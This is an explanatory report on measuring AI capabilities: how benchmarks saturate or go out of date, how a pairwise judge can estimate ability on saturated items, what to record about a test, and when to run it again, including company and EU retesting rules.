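MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, is a typical case. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3 had the best score in 2020, at 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

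### Recognising a worn-out test

LiveCodeBench, a set of more than 1,000 competitive programming problems, has reached the same stage. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.5% and the fifth-placed model 1.9 points behind. If two equally good models took separate tests of this size, their scores would differ by more than 2.6 points about one time in twenty by chance. The total scores therefore don't reveal a real difference between these models, though comparing them problem by problem might, because they all took the same problems. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

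The ranking of models can also stop reflecting their ability. On Vals AI's list, GPT-5 mini (86.6%) scores higher than the larger GPT-5 (85.9%) and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol (82.6%), even though GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Claude Fable 5 on a harder programming benchmark. The gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be chance, so something other than programming ability, perhaps a setting, is probably affecting the scores.

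The next step is to read the questions that the best models still get wrong. If GPT-4.1 missed every faulty question on MMLU, those questions would account for about two-thirds of its errors, and a better model could gain only three or four points. OpenAI's audit of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified found a similar problem, with tests that reject correct solutions.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks. For each one, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the standard error, a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is

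*S* = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores widens. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

"Nearly half" is a loose estimate because it depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. LiveCodeBench's 1,000 or so problems then count as about 32, and Vals AI's scores give it an index of 0.94. Counting every problem lowers the index to about 0.14. When the researchers counted every question in all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.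 Counting every question would make fewer benchmarks look saturated, but models have improved since the researchers collected their scores, so some of the 31 benchmarks that weren't saturated then probably are now.

The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so five models tied at 20% would get the same index as five tied at 80%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation. A new kind of model may make such a benchmark useful again.

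Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated. The share was 54.5% for those more than five years old, but the difference could be due to chance. Multiple-choice tests were saturated no more often than tests with open answers. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that keeping the questions private delays saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that privacy doesn't help. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated partly follows from how the index is calculated, since more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

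A benchmark's popularity is a poor guide to whether it still works. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected scores from developers' reports on 117 models released from 2025 to April 2026. AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, appeared in the reports for 61 models, and Humanity's Last Exam in those for 56. But AIME 2025 scored 0.12 for room left for improvement, where 1 is the most, while Humanity's Last Exam scored 0.63.

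Saturation can also be good news. If the bookkeeping firm's ten tasks are sound and AI passes all of them every time, the firm has learned that AI can do those tasks. It needs harder tasks only if it wants to choose between models or find out what else AI can do.

### Answer keys that go out of date

A sound test question can become faulty over time. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a point.

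*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge. It used an AI model to pick out the questions whose answers change over time, then a search system to look up the current answers.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive answers outdated by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
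| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions. If those made up a fifth of a benchmark, between 5% and 13% of its whole answer key would be out of date. Some of the mismatches are the search system's mistakes, since human reviewers judged about one in ten of its answers wrong.

The effect on scores was still substantial. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving an up-to-date answer on 17–24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues tested mostly small models from 2023 and 2024. A current model that can search the web would presumably find the up-to-date answer more often and so lose more points.

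BoolQ also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for repeating old information, because the benchmark supplies a passage with each question and some passages are out of date. Without the passages, the model agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the answer key. With them, it agreed with the key more often, by 12 percentage points.

A private test can become outdated in the same way. If the sales-tax rate changes, last year's return is no longer the right answer to the bookkeeper's task unless the instructions specify the year.

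### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Comparison with old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a harder benchmark | High, because experts must write and check the questions | Slow | Not possible without some link between the tests |
| Refresh the questions regularly | Moderate, but never ends | Fast once the system is running | Reliable only within one release |
| Add longer tasks and pay people to do them | Thousands of dollars for each of the longest tasks | Weeks for each task | Good, because both versions use human time |
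| Keep some old tasks in the new test | Low, mostly extra runs | Fast | Good if the best models still fail some of the shared tasks |

Humanity's Last Exam replaced MMLU as the broad test of academic knowledge, and the researcher who led MMLU helped write it. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and Lee gives 44.7% as the top score in April 2026. These figures don't show how much harder the exam is than MMLU.

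A new test may also change how models rank. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, switched its leaderboard to harder tests, and some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. The rankings alone can't show whether the old tests had stopped distinguishing between the models or the new ones measured different skills.

**Refreshed benchmarks.** LiveBench covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. The original paper, *LiveBench*, reported that the top models scored below 70% and that the benchmark's developers added questions every month. According to UK AISI's *LiveBench* page, they now replace all the questions every six months and delay publishing the newest ones, which gives AI developers less chance to train on them. Each release has a fixed set of tasks, so scores from the same release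 are comparable, according to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page. A higher score on a later release could come from a better model or from easier questions.

LiveCodeBench was meant to work similarly, by continually collecting new problems from programming contests. But its latest version in July 2026 was still release 6, with 1,055 problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. All of these problems are older than GPT-5, so a current model may have seen any of them in training. The benchmark therefore no longer protects against contamination, and it also no longer distinguishes between the best models.

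Fresh questions protect against contamination, but they don't prevent saturation unless they are also harder. A contest problem from this month is probably about as difficult as one from two years ago, and a model that solves nearly all the old ones without having memorized the answers will solve nearly all the new ones too. To address this, LiveBench adds harder versions of its tasks.

A benchmark can also change its scoring and keep its name. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) announced that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzle games, would compare models with the median person on each level instead of the second-best person. The same play can earn a higher score under the new rule, so anyone comparing scores across the change needs to recalculate the old ones.

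**Longer tasks.** METR measures difficulty in each set of tasks by how long the tasks take people, which allows a rough comparison between versions. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and timing three would cost at least $24,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

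Lee expected that tasks of up to 160 hours would keep METR's test useful for at least a couple more years. At the pace METR measured in November, a horizon of 27 hours would reach 160 hours in about nine months.

If a new test keeps some of the old tasks, evaluators can use item response theory to put both tests on one scale, even if no model takes both in full.

Shared tasks can link an old test to a new one only while models still fail some of them. If those tasks have a difficulty of 2, a model with an ability of 6 would pass 98% of them and one with an ability of 7 would pass 99%, and no practical number of shared tasks would reliably separate the two. Test builders therefore need to run both tests side by side before models pass nearly all of the old one. They also need to keep the shared tasks out of training data. If a new model has memorised them, the estimate of its ability will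 be too high, and so will the estimated difficulty of the new tasks.

### Predicting ability from tasks that models already pass

Two models can pass the same task but differ in how well they do it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether those differences can predict how the models will do on harder tasks. The paper is by researchers from LASR Labs (an AI safety research programme), the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations.

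They re-created saturation using past models and benchmarks. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. To make predictions about one half-year's models, the targets, they used models from the previous half-year, whose abilities they already knew, as references. The main results cover 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026, with seven or eight references for each period.

They did this separately for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, combining easy and hard benchmarks in each field. An item (a question or task) counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all got it right. The researchers used the other, unsaturated items to measure each target's true ability by item response theory, keeping each item's difficulty fixed across periods so that all the abilities in a field were on one scale.

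The methods they tested had to predict that ability from the saturated items alone, using only transcripts in which the model got the answer right. Pairwise judging was the most successful. One of the three strongest reference models reads a task and two correct transcripts, then decides which transcript came from the more capable model. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, on up to 100 items per field.

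The researchers then convert the judge's choices into an ability score. They first compare the reference models with one another, to learn how often the judge prefers the stronger of two models when the gap in their abilities is known. The relationship they fit is

ln(wins / losses) = *k* × (difference in ability)

where *k* measures how sensitive the judge is. Suppose the judge prefers the stronger model 75% of the time when the gap is one point. The odds are 3 to 1, so *k* is about 1.1. If a new model then wins 90% of its comparisons with a reference, the odds are 9 to 1, which puts it two points above that reference. The final prediction averages such estimates over all the references and benchmarks, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

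The baseline used scores alone. Every visible answer was correct, so scores couldn't separate the targets, and the baseline gave each of them the average ability of the references. Its mean squared error was 1.37, which is 5.3 times the error of pairwise judging (0.26). Three other methods were much less accurate than pairwise judging: measuring features such as length and hedging words (0.86), converting the text to numbers with an embedding model (1.01), and having a judge rate one transcript at a time from 1 to 10 (1.01).

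| Field | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error | Judging error as a share of baseline if every model must pass an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 118% |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 40% |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 | 49% |

The last column is the best guide to a fully saturated benchmark because it covers only items that every reference and target passed. In the main test, weaker models could still fail an item that the three strongest references had passed. On the items that every model passed, judging was still useful in coding and cybersecurity, but no better than the baseline in science. Agents can reach the same result in a long coding task in very different ways, while correct answers to a science question may leave little to compare.

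The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than the last half-year's average. None of the methods tested simply extends the trend. In coding, the models' average ability rose by 1.2 points from early to late 2025. Adding the same rise again would have predicted an average of 1.52 for early 2026; the actual average was 1.33. By a rough calculation from the published abilities, predicting 1.52 for every new model would have cut the baseline's error about eightfold, while judging cut it about fifteenfold. So in coding, judging was more accurate than extending the trend, but by a smaller margin than over the baseline.

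The judge relied heavily on the models' reasoning. Hiding it raised the error three- to fourfold in science, coding and cybersecurity. Companies usually hide the reasoning of their best models, so the researchers also judged six of these models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks with every model's reasoning removed. The predictions still beat the baseline for all six.

### When a new kind of model appears

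The method failed badly on the first reasoning models. The researchers used non-reasoning models from late 2024 as references to predict the mathematical ability of eight models from early 2025. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose predicted abilities were 2.1 to 3.0 points too low. On the simplest version of the scale, an error of that size means giving a model a 5–11% chance of solving a problem it would actually solve half the time. Over all eight models, judging did worse than the baseline, with an error of 3.97 compared with 3.41.

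The unfamiliar reasoning text was probably only part of the cause. Removing it lowered the error for the reasoning models to 3.37, which was still far higher than for the others. With only five models, the improvement could be luck. The method that measured features such as length did far worse, with an error of 578 over the eight models. Extending the trend would also have failed, predicting an average ability of about −1.1 when the actual figure was −0.1.

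In one of the study's examples, two models correctly answered a physics question, and the judge preferred the one that derived the result over the one that recalled it. The derivation contained a false statement, which the judge missed. The judge had picked the stronger model, but it seems to have rewarded the presence of a derivation rather than its quality. A judge with this bias could underrate a strong model that developers had trained to answer briefly.

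The usual check of the method's reliability leaves out one reference model at a time and predicts its ability from the rest. This would not have revealed the problem, because when all the references are of the old kind, the check can't show how well the method works on a new kind. Judging more transcripts doesn't solve the problem either, because the judge repeats the same mistake.

The references also go out of date. For science models from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. Even with recent references, judging did not beat the baseline in four of the ten mathematics and science tests that went back to early 2024.

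Pairwise judging costs $55–105 for each half-year's models, which is cheap enough for routine use. It gives a reasonable early estimate for a new coding model that resembles its predecessors. But an evaluator who relied on it to spot dangerous abilities in early 2025 would have seriously underestimated the models that had just made the largest advance. When models start to reason, use tools or present their work in a new way, evaluators need to recalibrate the judge by running several of the new models on tasks that those models still sometimes fail. They therefore need some harder tasks ready before the new models arrive.

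## Recording results and deciding when to test again

When a new model comes out, testers can repeat an old test, or judge whether it needs repeating, only if the original testers recorded enough about how they ran it. Many testers leave out even basic details. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor searched gave the date of the test, which is one of the easiest things to record.

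### What to write down

| Item | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Model | The full identifier, and the company that hosted it |
| Date | The first and last day of testing, for each model |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness, and limits on tokens, time and money |
| Prompts and files | The exact text and files the model received, including anything the tester shortened |
| Scaffold | Its name and version, and the tools it provided |
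| Attempts | The result of each one, not only the total |
| Grading | The criterion, and who or what applied it |
| Transcripts | Every attempt in full, including the passes |
| Next test | An event that would prompt it, and a latest date |

Some medical researchers already come close to this. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 models on 1,173 reports from three Chinese hospitals. They list each model's version, such as Qwen3.6-Plus-2026-04-02, and the company whose service they used to access it. They also give the prompts and set the models' randomness to zero. Testing ran from 10 November 2025 to 25 April 2026, and the paper appeared six months later.

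On a subset of 210 cases, physicians were better than the models at finding basic errors in reports. This result covers models up to about GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The testing lasted more than five months, so the record would have been more useful if it included the dates of each model's runs. Each model had only one attempt at each case, so we can't tell how much its answers vary from run to run.

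Details that look trivial can matter most when someone repeats a test. In February 2024 a German team tested whether Claude 2 could judge the risk of bias in 100 randomised trials, meaning how far flaws in a trial might have distorted its results. Claude 2 struggled with very long protocols, so the team gave it compressed versions, while the human reviewers could read the full protocols and write to the trials' investigators. Because the team reported this workaround, anyone repeating the study knows to start by giving a current model the full protocols.

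In *Response to: Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2026) agreed with a critic that evaluations of a single model go out of date quickly. They want future studies to include a plan for re-evaluation and to report the model version, run date, prompts and data. They recommend RAISE, guidance on using AI responsibly in research reviews. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, also calls for reporting the model's version and settings.

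*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark score should also release the content of each item, the test conditions, the model's response and the score for that response. Every benchmark run produces this information, but evaluators usually discard it once they have the average. The paper presents OpenEval, a public archive built to show that sharing this information is feasible. The archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received, because evaluators often reword questions or add instructions.

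With item-level records, evaluators who find a mistake in the answer key can regrade the saved responses without paying to run the models again. They can also see which tasks a system nearly passed, which they couldn't tell from a total such as "six out of ten."

The main objection to releasing item-level data is contamination, because later models may be trained on the published questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* considers this problem manageable compared with relying on scores that nobody can check. For a test still in use, a reasonable compromise is to publish the result of every attempt under an item number, then release the questions and responses once the test is no longer used.

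### Turning a vague claim into a dated one

Suppose the owner of the bookkeeping firm says, "AI can't do our sales-tax return." An invented record of the test behind that remark might read:

> On 1 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort made five separate attempts at last year's second-quarter sales-tax return (task 7). It had the receipts, the firm's list of categories, an earlier return, a spreadsheet tool and a budget of $5 per attempt. Two attempts passed. In the other three, the model estimated the amount of at least one missing receipt and got everything else right. The bookkeeper graded all five against the written criterion and saved the transcripts. The next test is due when a new frontier model comes out or the instructions change, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest.

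The owner's version makes the task sound hopeless, but the record shows a near-miss with one recurring mistake. The firm might fix it that afternoon by telling the model never to estimate a missing amount. The record also guards against treating two passes as proof that the system is ready, because two passes in five attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85% (95% confidence interval).

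### What should prompt another test

A new frontier model is the most obvious reason to test again, but there are others:

- **A better scaffold or a missing tool.** A change of scaffold alone nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench.
- **A lower price.** If a bank reconciliation costs $8 in tokens and the firm will pay $5, a 40% price cut makes the same model worth testing again. A lower price also buys more attempts, or more reasoning, for the same money.
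- **A near-miss last time.** A system that passed two attempts in five needs much less improvement than one that misunderstood the job.
- **A decision that depends on the answer.** If the owner is about to hire a second bookkeeper, a six-month-old result isn't good enough, even if no other trigger has occurred.

The last of these matters most, because nobody needs to keep retesting a task if they would do the same thing whether AI passed or failed.

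### Estimating when a failure might become a pass

Time horizons offer a rough way to choose the date. The horizons that tdo reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 imply a 26% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours. On METR's logistic curve for GPT-5, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.76. If the best available horizon doubles every 3.6 months, then after *m* months

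odds = 0.36 × 1.76^(*m*/3.6)

where 0.36 is the odds that correspond to a 26% chance.

| Months later | Doublings | Chance on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26% |
| 3.6 | 1 | 39% |
| 7.2 | 2 | 53% |
| 10.8 | 3 | 66% |
| 14.4 | 4 | 78% |

Someone who needs AI to succeed at least half the time would plan to test again after about seven months, and someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time would wait about fifteen. New models arrive every few weeks or months and capability rises in jumps, so it makes sense to test the release nearest the planned date.

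The calculation assumes a constant pace, but the pace has changed in the past. When GPT-5 came out, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The historical rate would have given a predicted chance of 39% after 7.2 months, and the 2025 rate would have given 47%. The 53% in the table relies on a rate that METR measured more than a year later.

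The starting point may also be wrong. If the human times were off by a factor of 2.3, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, every date in the table would move by about four months.

The curve must also keep its shape, and each doubling must be about as hard as the last. The flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found ends at 30 minutes, so it doesn't affect an eight-hour task.

People can also easily misapply the result to a single task. The 26% is an average over many eight-hour tasks, some of which GPT-5 may fail every time. The success rate on such a task might stay at zero through several releases and then rise to nearly 100% with the next. The projection is better suited to a set of tasks. For 20 eight-hour tasks, it gives about five passes at first and ten or eleven after two doublings.

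All of this concerns tidy software tasks, and Naam is probably right that horizons are shorter on messier work. The bookkeeping firm therefore can't assume that AI has a 26% chance of successfully completing a day's worth of the firm's accounts.

For 20 November 2026, fifteen months after GPT-5's release, the projection gives a horizon of about 45 hours and an 80% chance of success on an eight-hour task. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, on a different set of tasks. With the same slope, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to a 73% chance on the eight-hour task. The projected horizon was two-thirds too long, but the projected chance was only seven points too high, because the chance of success changes slowly with the horizon. The method is therefore more useful for deciding when to repeat a test than for predicting the horizon.

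### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The longest measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40.

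Fifty days later, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer) and had converted a large game to run on a different system. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, though their specifications were unusually precise. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

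Cotra also argued more generally that splitting the debugging of one fault among several people hardly helps, because each step depends on the last, while a month-long software project is much easier to divide. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague suggested measuring difficulty by how long a whole team would need, so that easily divided projects wouldn't count as very long tasks.

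On the published numbers, the January forecast she abandoned was better than her March guess. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January median. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the figure would reach about 35 hours by 31 December, still within her January range and about a third of her March guess.

The comparison is not quite fair, because METR had changed the tasks. When it enlarged its test in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by more than half. METR (2026) attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the new software that ran the tests. The November tasks may instead have lowered measured horizons. If Opus 4.6 really had a 12-hour horizon in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best model in November should have reached about 75 hours. Either progress after February was slower than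 that, or Opus 4.6 would have a much shorter horizon on the November tasks. The second explanation is plausible, since the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours. The best evidence would be the score of Opus 4.6 on the November tasks.

Cotra had also warned that METR might struggle to create tasks that could measure time horizons through the end of the year, so she doubted anyone could check all of her March guess.

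Forecasters have been wrong in the other direction too. Before GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 might be very fast, which could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. We can learn from both cases because the forecasters wrote down a number, a date and the test they had in mind.

### Changes without a new name

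A developer can change a model, or the system around it, without changing the model's name. The best-known study of this is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. It found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June (recounted in *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026). Half the numbers were prime, so 51% is close to chance.

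The result doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost the underlying ability, although many people took it as proof that the model had become less intelligent. Chen and colleagues found that the June version was less likely to work step by step when the prompt asked it to, which explained part of the drop. GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over the same period. The drop was still a real problem for anyone whose work relied on that prompt.

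Cummins-Mburu and colleagues built GardenBench to catch such changes. It has about 100 short tests in 11 groups, such as naming a bird from a photograph, decoding a word and counting the clothes in a closet. A program sends the same prompts at 2 a.m. each day, gives each model one attempt without tools, and accepts only an exact match. A complete run costs about $50.

From 17 to 31 August 2026, scores moved up and down daily with no steady rise or fall for any model, and models often swapped places in the ranking. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the movements may reflect changes to the models after release, but chance could easily explain most of them. If a model always passed or always failed each of two-thirds of 100 tests, and had an even chance on each of the rest, its score would typically vary by about three points from day to day without any change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol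 averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. With that much variation, GPT-5.5 would still score higher on about 40% of days even if the one-point lead were real.

The evidence from an earlier trial is also weak. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had altered the model. The alteration may have caused the drop, but 26 July was the model's best day of the trial, and scores tend to fall after an unusually good day.

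Daily testing can still detect real changes if the tester compares averages over longer periods. With the same assumptions about luck, a day-to-day change would have to exceed about eight points to stand out, but a change in the weekly average would only have to exceed about three.

GardenBench also shows why testers should keep models' responses. Claude Fable 5 averaged 15% on the ciphers, while the less expensive Opus 5 averaged 85%. Anthropic's models often added their reasoning when the prompt had asked for the answer alone, and the grader marked any response with extra text wrong. Fable 5 may therefore have decoded many of the words correctly. Readers can't tell from the published averages, and the tests are private to prevent contamination.

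### Fixing a version and repeating old passes

A firm that depends on an AI system can reduce unannounced changes by asking for a fixed version, often called a snapshot. Many companies put the snapshot's date in the model's identifier, but only 2 of the 16 identifiers that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues list include a date. An undated identifier may refer to a fixed version or to whichever version the company currently offers, so the firm has to check the company's documentation.

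Open models give more control, because a firm that runs one on its own computers decides when to change it. If another company hosts the model, that company can still change the software or settings. Even if the model stays the same, the scaffold may update itself, and the websites an agent visits may change.

A fixed version eventually falls behind newer models, and AI companies retire old versions. The safest way to switch is to run the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks, including ones the old version passes. AISI found that new models can do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, so a firm that retests only the tasks the old version failed will miss some losses.

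Trying each task the old version passed a few times will usually catch a serious loss of ability. If the new version succeeds only half the time at a task the old one always passed, three attempts will include at least one failure 88% of the time. If it succeeds 80% of the time, three attempts will include a failure only about half the time. Smaller losses therefore take more attempts to find, and those attempts are worth making for a task such as payroll, where one mistake in five would be unacceptable.

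### Retesting rules for dangerous abilities

AI companies have set their own rules for when to repeat tests of dangerous abilities. Their early safety frameworks tied the tests to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy each set a different threshold. The companies have since revised these documents, so the table compares approaches and is not a guide to current commitments.

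The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on reports and on triggers that each company chooses. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Trigger based on the model | Trigger based on time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Effective compute more than doubles | None fixed |
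| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold increase in effective compute | Every three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
| EU code, July 2025 | Points the company sets in advance, such as an amount of compute or a stage of development | An updated report at least every six months on its most capable models, with some exceptions |

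A compute threshold triggers a new test after a much larger training run, however soon it comes, but not after someone builds a better scaffold for an existing model. A time limit covers improvements of every kind, though the test may come late. The EU code also requires an earlier update if new evidence seriously undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable.

Six months is a long interval at the current pace, because an ability that was rare at one test could be common by the next. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months, and the chance of success in the eight-hour example rises from 26% to 48%. The interval is safer if the company adds protections as soon as a model nearly passes a test.

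### Choosing what to repeat

Few organisations can run every test on every release. METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all for each model. The attempts could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs and people have to check for cheating. METR therefore skips some releases, so a model's absence from its graph is not evidence that the model is weak. In mid-2026 METR had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

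The cost of testing is also rising. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of benchmarking frontier models grows 3- to 18-fold each year. They also report that testing GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games cost $26,000 at its most efficient setting. Even GardenBench would cost about $18,000 a year at $50 a day, and it runs the most expensive models less often than the others.

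It works well to run small, cheap tests often and full tests rarely, because a small test can reveal that something has changed and a full test can then show what. The small tests should include tasks the system sometimes fails, since tasks it always passes will reveal only a large loss of ability.

The bookkeeping firm can divide its ten tasks in a similar way. Suppose it relies on AI for five of them, and AI came close to passing three and nowhere near passing the other two. When a new model comes out, the firm makes three attempts at each of the five and five attempts at each near-miss. With a $5 limit per attempt, these 30 attempts cost at most $150. The firm tries the other two tasks once each, in case the new model does unexpectedly well, and makes more attempts only if one of them passes or comes close.

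The bookkeeper's time is likely to cost more than the tokens. If grading takes 15 minutes per attempt, those 32 attempts take a full working day. The firm can save much of that time by having a program check the totals, so that the bookkeeper grades only the letters and explanations. It can also skip a release that is just a smaller version of a model it has already tested, unless the lower price would change what the firm does.

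If nobody has rerun a test by its deadline, the firm should change the entry from "fails" to "not tested since December 2026".
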